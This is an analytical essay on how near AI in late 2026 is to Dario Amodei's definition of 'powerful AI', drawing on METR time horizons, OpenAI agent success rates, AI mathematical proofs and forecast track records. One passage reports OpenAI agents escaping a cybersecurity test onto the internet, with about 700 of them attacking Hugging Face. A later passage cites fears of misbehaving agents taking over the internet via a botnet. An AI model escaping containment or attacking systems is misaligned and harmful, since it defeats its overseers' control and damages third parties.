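Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer that takes one second per attempt can score 10,000 in under three hours, while an expert who takes half an hour per attempt would need about two and a half years of full-time work.

Some decisions are harder to score, no matter how much money is spent. A laboratory may not know for a year whether it chose a good research direction, and it never sees how the alternatives would have gone. Human judges also make mistakes, and a model rewarded for their approval may learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones.

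Most benchmarks are biased toward tasks that can be scored automatically. Developers therefore train models on the kind of task that is easiest to measure. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but warns that these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. A chart of time horizons could rise steeply even if AI's judgment were improving slowly.

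Amodei expects skills to spread from checkable tasks to other tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's test can't support the conclusions people draw from it, such as that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The best way to settle whether test results carry over to judgment is to test judgment directly.

### METR's tests of judgment

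The November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues, which extended METR's time horizons to harder tasks, also covered work that calls for judgment. In one task, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new evaluations (tests of what AI can do). METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

METR designs evaluations itself, so the graders knew what they needed. Designing them is also part of AI research, so a company that wanted to automate its research would have to automate this too. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, which no automatic check would catch. But a specialist organization sets a high standard, and many designs by human researchers would presumably fail to meet it.

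Models are getting better at this. METR rates the work of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless work can clear the bar without being useful. Two verbal grades can show improvement, but they aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

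In the other task, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. The result matters outside philosophy because a researcher who can't tell a weak argument from a strong one will waste time on bad ideas. A model that could rate arguments well could also supply the missing scores for reinforcement learning, so progress on this task might speed up progress on many others.

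Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more research.

METR (2026) had already seen something similar in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. In September, METR (2026) judged the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better than another recent Anthropic model on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the September summary before METR approved the final text.

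These tests support the critics' claim that models' judgment lags behind their coding, but they provide little evidence about how long the lag will last. Models went from clearly inadequate to borderline at one kind of judgment within a year, which suggests that judgment has not stalled.

### How often agents succeed at OpenAI's own work

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its researchers give to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands on their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company uses an AI classifier to determine whether an agent succeeded, and groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

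The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a November follow-up that gave the share of tasks agents finished without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of the table show those figures, and the other two come from drawing METR's type of curve through the middle of each time band.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
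| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon on real tasks grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling time but faster than the seven months METR originally reported.

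The 80% horizon hardly moved, but that result is not very reliable. The horizon lies well outside the two time bands, so small changes in the data shift it a lot. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, it would have been 28 minutes.

The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned what to delegate, which would make the agents' improvement look larger than it was, or they may have delegated more ambitious tasks, which would make it look smaller.

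Coding agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A computer can check much of that code, for instance by measuring its speed, so ease of checking can't be the only thing that affects success. This code has to fit into a large system that many people are changing, which benchmark tasks seldom require.

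In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone failed about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true because the intern gets human help, but the announcement gives a much more flattering picture of what agents can do.

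### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compares internal 80% horizons from OpenAI's data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with horizons extrapolated for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

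In a more dramatic comparison, Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam's larger ratios depend on a doubtful extrapolation. METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50% success, and the matching 80% horizon is probably three to seven hours, far below Naam's 26.7 hours. His smaller ratios are better supported. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, near the top of METR's range, so a large gap between tests and work seems to exist even without the extrapolation.

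But the two kinds of horizon measure somewhat different things. METR timed newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own engineers on one small set of tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, 12 minutes of their time could correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale.

Some real tasks are also impossible, an objection Naam lists among those he received. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to make a bad idea work. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If its success rate fell with task length as gradually as in the curve METR fitted for GPT-5, that alone would make the 80% horizon more than five times shorter.

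Work also usually allows for conversation. An agent that asks one question and then finishes the job is useful, but the job does not count as a success without intervention. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had involved at least one intervention.

Together, differences like these could account for most of a 33-fold gap, though nobody has measured their size at OpenAI. Other differences would have the opposite effect. Researchers probably avoid giving agents tasks they expect them to fail, and dropping unclear outcomes may remove some quiet failures. Naam also mentions the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Only Anthropic can test that, by publishing comparable figures, and Naam criticizes it for not doing so.

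Even a large gap between test results and real work would matter little to Amodei's forecast if it stayed the same size. At 50 percent success, METR's horizon is 27 hours, about 12 times the one implied by OpenAI's data. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would stay only 13 months behind the tests. But if the horizon on real tasks doubles every five months, the gap widens, and agents would complete half of month-long projects at OpenAI in about May 2029, compared with September 2027 for METR tasks of the same length.

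Naam says the gap is growing, and the rough calculation supports this. But two readings seven months apart can't establish a trend, and it would take another year or so of such data to be confident. The evidence already shows that "27 hours" is not the length of job one can hand to an AI without checking on it.

### Trials with experienced developers

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

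The best models of the time did respectably on METR's tests, with a time horizon of about an hour, but they gave the programmers no practical benefit. The programmers already knew their projects thoroughly, so an AI could add little, and the programmers had to spend time checking and correcting what it wrote.

That result is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes new data suggesting that more recent models make developers materially faster.

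METR no longer trusts this kind of trial, however, because AI has become too useful to withhold. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. For example, if AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest, it saves 25 percent overall, assuming the tasks are equally long. But METR would measure no saving if the developer kept the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the one in the raw data. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time taken to finish one task no longer shows how much they get done.

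The 2025 trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, though not of what AI can do today. That misjudgment is a reason to discount surveys such as OpenAI's, in which the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

### What limits the value of more intelligence

Amodei himself thinks that extra intelligence often achieves less than one would expect. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he compares it to pilots in an air force. Hiring more of them doesn't help much once the planes run out. He names five things that intelligence can run short of or run up against:

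| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animals and cells grow at a fixed pace | Experiments that no longer need live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physics has many theories and few new measurements | Build a better accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little |
| Human constraints | Laws, habits and public fears held back nuclear power | Make clinical trials cheaper or less necessary |
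| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Because of these limits, doubling AI's ability may not double what people get from it. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI designs it twice as fast, patients get it after nine years instead of ten. Doubling the speed again saves another six months, and even instant design would leave eight years of testing.

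In a chaotic system the returns are lower still, because exponential growth in ability can produce only linear growth in results. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days, and reducing it a thousandfold adds only about 20 days.

The practical effect of AI could lag behind its test scores for a long time and then catch up suddenly. If AI can do nine of the ten steps in a job, a person still has to be there for the tenth. An AI that can also do the tenth may be only slightly more capable, but the job no longer needs a person.

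Amodei expects powerful AI to find ways around many of the obstacles over time. He guesses that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace. This estimate already allows for severe bottlenecks, since a "country of geniuses" would otherwise work faster. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him mostly about how quickly the obstacles, particularly the human ones, will be overcome, and a time-horizon chart contains no information about that.

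### What slow adoption can show

Electric motors worked for decades before most factories made good use of them. The modest use of AI in most workplaces may likewise reflect slow adoption, though critics sometimes treat it as a sign that AI can't do the work. A bank, for example, may avoid a capable AI because of regulators, old software or managers' habits. But an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would require less reorganization than electric motors did, so it might spread faster than earlier technologies.

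AI companies face few of these barriers. Their staff understand the technology, and cost hardly limits how much they use it. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives figures of up to $23,000 a day.

AI is doing more of the work at these companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it deserves some caution. OpenAI's researchers told interviewers that people had supplied the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher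 had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

The same researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They had to step in or accept failure on more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Slow adoption can't explain this, because the researchers had every reason to use agents and almost unlimited access to them. Some of the tasks may have been impossible or badly described, but much of the shortfall must come from what the agents still cannot do.

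## How near the AI of late 2026 is to the definition

As of early December 2026, no publicly known AI system met all six parts of Amodei's definition. AI companies can probably run enough copies fast enough, and the copies can work together. AI has solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians could not. But most of its other skills are weaker, and it still fails too often to work alone for weeks as a good employee would.

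| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Partly met | Clear in mathematics, arguable in programming, unproven in most sciences |
| Has a remote worker's tools and uses them better than anyone | Unmet | AI has the tools but not the skill |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Some long projects succeed, but too many ordinary tasks fail |
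| Controls robots and equipment through a computer | Met | The definition sets no level of skill |
| Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Probably met | The speed fits, and the largest data centres seem big enough |
| Copies work separately or together | Met | About 10,000 agents worked on one proof |

### Mathematics and the other fields

Amodei's first example of intelligence is proving unsolved theorems, and AI did this repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that the proof shows a smooth outside force can make the equations break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours.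 It took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and check it.

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought OpenAI's proof introduced a completely new construction. Her assessment counts against the idea that AI only recombines methods people have already found.

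The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, likely more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

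Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. In an earlier attempt, in August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude to try the problem and left every mathematical choice to it. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66 percent of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous record of about 42 percent. AI can therefore break records in mathematics without an expert's guidance, but an expert helped with its most famous result.

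AI is still much worse at explaining mathematics. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, gave up after more than 250,000 pages, and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". A great mathematician can normally tell colleagues why a theorem is true. But Amodei's example requires only a proof, so AI has met it.

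AI is close to meeting another of his examples, building difficult software from scratch. In March, Cotra listed a web browser, a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run) and a new version of a large game that AI had built, each of which would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and these projects were unusually well specified. OpenAI's researchers delegate less tidy tasks, and agents working alone still fail more than half of those that would take a person two to four hours. AI may well be better than the best programmers at one part of programming, building something that somebody has described exactly.

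The evidence from the sciences is thinner. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, access to papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science, and proposed untested laboratory experiments in a sixth. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They compare much of the work to the small advances that make up most of a working scientist's output, which would be impressive from a new colleague but is well below the level of Nobel Prize work.

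80,000 Hours expects AI to start solving more open problems in theoretical physics, computer science, and chemical and biological modelling over the next year or two. If that is right, other fields will follow mathematics. But in the fields it lists first, researchers work mostly on computers and can check the answers, which is not true of much of biology and engineering.

"Extremely good novels" is untestable as worded because it doesn't specify how good a novel must be. 80,000 Hours cites a *New York Times* test from March 2026 in which most people preferred AI writing to work by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. This is good evidence that AI can write appealing prose, but little evidence that it can write good novels, which need a plot and characters that hold together over hundreds of pages. A fair test would set a standard first, then have experienced readers compare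 whole books without knowing who wrote them.

### Working like the best remote employee

AI can use text, sound, images, a keyboard and the internet, so it has most of the tools that the second property lists. But Amodei's definition also requires it to use all of them better than the most capable people in the world.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recently finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours using only what appeared on the screen, which 80,000 Hours puts at around the human level. A model from early 2025 was terrible at Pokémon. But the fastest human players need only a few hours. In METR's earlier measurements, AI's time horizon was also 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon for software tasks would correspond to about 16 to 40 minutes for operating a computer by sight. The gap may have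 shrunk since, but to meet the definition AI would have to close it and then overtake the best people.

The evidence is mixed on the third property, working alone for days or weeks. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for nearly four days, and Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents worked for weeks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents also worked together for days, but on something nobody had asked for. They escaped from a cybersecurity test onto the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were persistent, but Amodei's definition describes a smart employee who also asks for clarification when necessary.

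Reliability is the larger problem. According to 80,000 Hours, AI in September could do tasks of about three hours on METR's tests with 80 percent success. An employee who failed one three-hour job in five would need a lot of supervision.

Teams of agents may partly get around this. Cotra argues that month-long software projects are often made up of several smaller tasks. If so, AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. Mathematics suits teams especially well, because a computer can check each piece before anyone builds on it.

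The fourth property is much easier to meet, because Amodei requires only that AI can control existing robots and equipment through a computer and sets no standard for how well. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*), and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a real humanoid running its robotics models had picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. Laboratory equipment that already takes commands from a computer should be easier to operate than a humanoid robot, though operating it is a separate skill from choosing a worthwhile experiment.

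### Copies, speed and teamwork

The agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote about 130 billion tokens, which gives an estimate of AI speed. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, each averaged 41 tokens a second, or about 31 words. A good typist manages about one word a second, and someone composing a proof is far slower. So the agents were comfortably within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed.

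The number of copies is harder to establish, because nobody has announced a project with millions of agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that the run cost OpenAI about $1 million in computing. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, that would pay for about 5,700 chips for 88 hours, with each chip running nearly two agents. At that rate, Colossus 2, which has the computing power of 1.5 million such chips, could run about 2.6 million agents. If the run actually cost three times as much, Colossus 2 could run just under 900,000.

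The definition requires only that the computers used for training could run that many copies, so it doesn't matter that companies normally need them for other work. A developer that trains on a site as large as Colossus 2 therefore probably meets the requirement, but one with a tenth of the chips does not.

The AI of late 2026 almost certainly meets the definition's requirement for teamwork. In the August work on the Riemann hypothesis, one model generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. A few weeks later, ten thousand agents worked on Navier–Stokes. These projects don't show that agents can run a company or a hospital together, but Amodei requires only that they can work together as human colleagues do, and large groups of people also do better on some projects than others.

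### How much depends on the wording

Someone could call most of the unmet parts met by reading them generously.

| Phrase | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" | Beats a given laureate in most fields: met | Beats the best expert in each field: unmet in most |
| "Most relevant fields" | Three of the five Amodei names: arguable | Most fields of skilled work: unmet |
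| "Hours, days, or weeks" | The machine runs that long and sometimes succeeds: met | It reliably does work that takes a person that long: unmet |

How near today's AI is to the definition depends greatly on how the first row is read. Amodei must mean that AI outdoes a biology laureate in biology, a chemistry laureate in chemistry, and so on, because he also requires it to outdo the most capable people at a remote worker's tasks. If AI only had to beat a single laureate in most fields, it would already pass against almost any of them, since a laureate in chemistry usually knows little law, programming or number theory.

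Even within mathematics, the verdict on AI depends on whether it is judged by its best work or its typical work. People win Nobel Prizes for their best work, and judging AI the same way favours it. But companies usually publish AI's successes without saying how many problems it tried. Epoch AI's list of 50 unsolved research problems is more useful because the total is known. AI had solved six of them by September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That may be a better result than it looks, since human mathematicians had solved none of the problems before they were listed.

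Amodei lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, followed by "etc." Someone who accepts that AI meets the standard in mathematics, programming and writing can count a majority of the five named fields without any evidence from biology or engineering. Amodei probably did not intend the fields to be counted this way, and the fields he cares about most in his essay, such as medicine, are among those where AI's abilities are least proven.

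A single system must also have all six properties. An OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, while Anthropic's Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis and played Pokémon, so a list of the best AI results overstates what any single system can do. Amodei allows powerful AI to consist of several models working together, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models do not work on the same task for the same customer.

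A generous reader could therefore accept that AI has the first and third properties today. The second is the main obstacle, because "the most capable humans in the world" leaves little room for interpretation. Without that phrase, it would be much harder to say whether powerful AI had arrived.

### Tests that give a score

Other researchers have tried to make general AI easier to measure. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by how many skilled adults they outperform.

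| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rate general systems separately from narrow ones, and in 2023 they put ChatGPT at the "emerging" level of general AI. On this scale, Amodei's second property requires superhuman performance, and his first requires something close to it in most fields. The scale's main advantage is that it measures partial progress. A system that reaches the 90th percentile at most office work would count as progress on the scale, though it would not meet Amodei's definition. But Morris and colleagues did not supply a finished set of tasks, so people can still disagree about what to test.

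*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a fuller test. It defines AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores this on ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 a little under 60.

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A model with that weakness would score only 90 even if it were perfect at everything else. Amodei's definition doesn't mention memory, but an employee who forgot everything learned last week would struggle with a month-long project. Developers have workarounds, such as having agents keep written notes. 80,000 Hours lists the inability to keep learning on the job as one of the biggest weaknesses of current systems.

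The two scores are about 30 points apart, and the models came out 29 months apart. At that pace, a model would reach 100 percent in early 2029. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, but this one would put AI that merely matches an educated adult more than a year later than the AI that Amodei thinks could outdo Nobel laureates. One explanation is that Amodei is too optimistic. Another is that AI can excel at mathematics and science while remaining worse than most adults at remembering things. In that case, general competence and genius are different goals, and AI could reach them in either order.

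The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to use, it was 2116. The 69-year gap is far too large to reflect only the time needed to install machines, so many respondents must have reacted to the wording. Different descriptions of the same milestone also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

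### A threshold on a smooth curve

Amodei believes that AI improves smoothly, but he names one point on the curve "powerful AI" for a practical reason. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he uses it as the "threshold" from which he counts five to ten years of rapid progress in medicine and other fields.

If AI improves smoothly, AI slightly worse than the best biologists should be almost as useful to medicine as AI slightly better than them, so nothing special happens when it meets the definition. The six properties also arrive at different times. Suppose AI had enough copies in 2026, outdid experts in most fields in 2028 and became reliable enough to work alone in 2029. By the strict definition, Amodei's clock would start in 2029, although mathematicians would have felt the effects three years earlier.

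Amodei could reply that ability can rise smoothly while its effects appear suddenly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of booking a hotel, which might take 20 steps. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would finish only about 12 percent of bookings. At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 82 percent, enough to make it a useful assistant.

This is still a smooth change, since an AI with 95 percent reliability per step would finish 36 percent of 20-step bookings and one with 98 percent would finish 67 percent. But people's decision to rely on it is abrupt. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and expected them to take another decade to work. Two months later he tried newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". At a doubling time of four months, AI's time horizon would have grown only about 40 percent in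 those two months.

The Riemann hypothesis changed status even faster. In August, AI proved that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, and in November it proved this for all of them. Extrapolating the earlier rise from 42 to 66 percent could not have predicted the full proof. Mathematicians can't usually prove such a conjecture by raising the percentage a little at a time, so a proof can come suddenly even when the ability behind it has been building up for years.

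There are many thresholds, and they lie at different points for hotel bookings, code and cancer research. Amodei's definition is a better marker of the end of this process than of the point where the effects begin. Planners would do better with several smaller markers. Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make people who expect AGI to take a long time reconsider: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by December 2026. METR's best measured horizon was 27 hours, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August.

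### How the forecasts have done

A forecast can fairly be counted as wrong only if its date passes without the event, or if the event happens much earlier than predicted, so it is too early to score most forecasts of when powerful AI or AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use their own milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable with Amodei's.

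| Forecast of arrival | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | Has not arrived, but "could" makes this almost impossible to get wrong |
| Hassabis, January 2025: AGI probably 3–5 years away | Due 2028 to 2030 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Has not arrived, with a few months left |
| Amodei, January 2026: a decent chance within 1–2 years, a very strong chance in the next few | First date is January 2027 |
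| Amodei, June 2026: likely if the trend lasts another year or two | Due mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project: medians from May to November 2027 | Not yet due |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023: median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task | Not yet due |

Anthropic's forecast is the most at risk of being wrong, because the company wrote that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. For it to come true, AI would have to become far more reliable, and better than the best people at a wide range of computer work, within about four months. That seems unlikely, though Anthropic's shorter version of the definition is easier to meet.

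Amodei's predicted dates have been fairly stable. In January 2025 he thought powerful capabilities were two to three years away, which means 2027 to the start of 2028. A year later he said one to two years, which is the same period. In June 2026 he still spoke of a year or two, which made the period five months later. One delay of that size is unremarkable, but if he still says "a year or two" in mid-2027, his predicted dates will have started to move later as time passes.

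In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March 2027 at the earliest), a group of misbehaving agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", so he evidently didn't think they had reached those levels yet.

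Shorter-term forecasts are more useful for judging the forecasters, because the deadlines for some of them have already passed. Amodei made two about programming in March 2025, in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve.

| Forecast of progress | Outcome by early December 2026 |
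|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, 2022: a language model will never learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Wrong within about a year |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code within 3–6 months | Probably wrong, though close at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code within 12 months | Did not happen |
| 80,000 Hours, August 2025: AI scores 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | Far too low, as AI had nearly a full score by September |
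| Karpathy, October 2025: agents need another decade to work | Too slow, at least for coding |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, probably between 15 and 40 | Close, at 27 hours in November |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026: an S-curve for time horizons that turned in June 2025 | Wrong, as horizons passed its ceiling |
| Cotra, March 2026: a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year | Looks too high |

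The 90 percent forecast is hard to score because people count AI-written code in different ways. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2026, ten months after Amodei spoke, that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. In June, Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code. The share presumably didn't fall, so the two figures must measure different things. The forecast also covered code from other companies, most of which use AI for coding less than Anthropic does.

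In March, after a surprisingly strong result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November measurement of 27 hours was far closer to her January forecast. At the current rate of progress, it would reach about 33 hours by the end of December, still within her original range. METR had changed to harder tasks by November, so her March forecast might look better on the old ones, but those were too easy to give a reliable answer. She may have reacted too strongly to the Opus 4.6 result, which was a single noisy measurement.

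People who doubted that AI would soon gain particular abilities have made worse forecasts than Amodei. His forecast was months too early, at least for Anthropic, while LeCun ruled out something that models soon learned, and Karpathy expected to wait a decade for something that began to work within months. 80,000 Hours, though not sceptical, underestimated progress in mathematics by years. But LeCun's and Karpathy's forecasts come from an article arguing that AGI by 2030 is plausible, and its author had reason to pick sceptics who turned out to be wrong. Sceptics about the date of powerful AI have done better. Anyone who predicted in October 2024 that it would not arrive by the end of 2026 will be right unless it arrives in the next few weeks.
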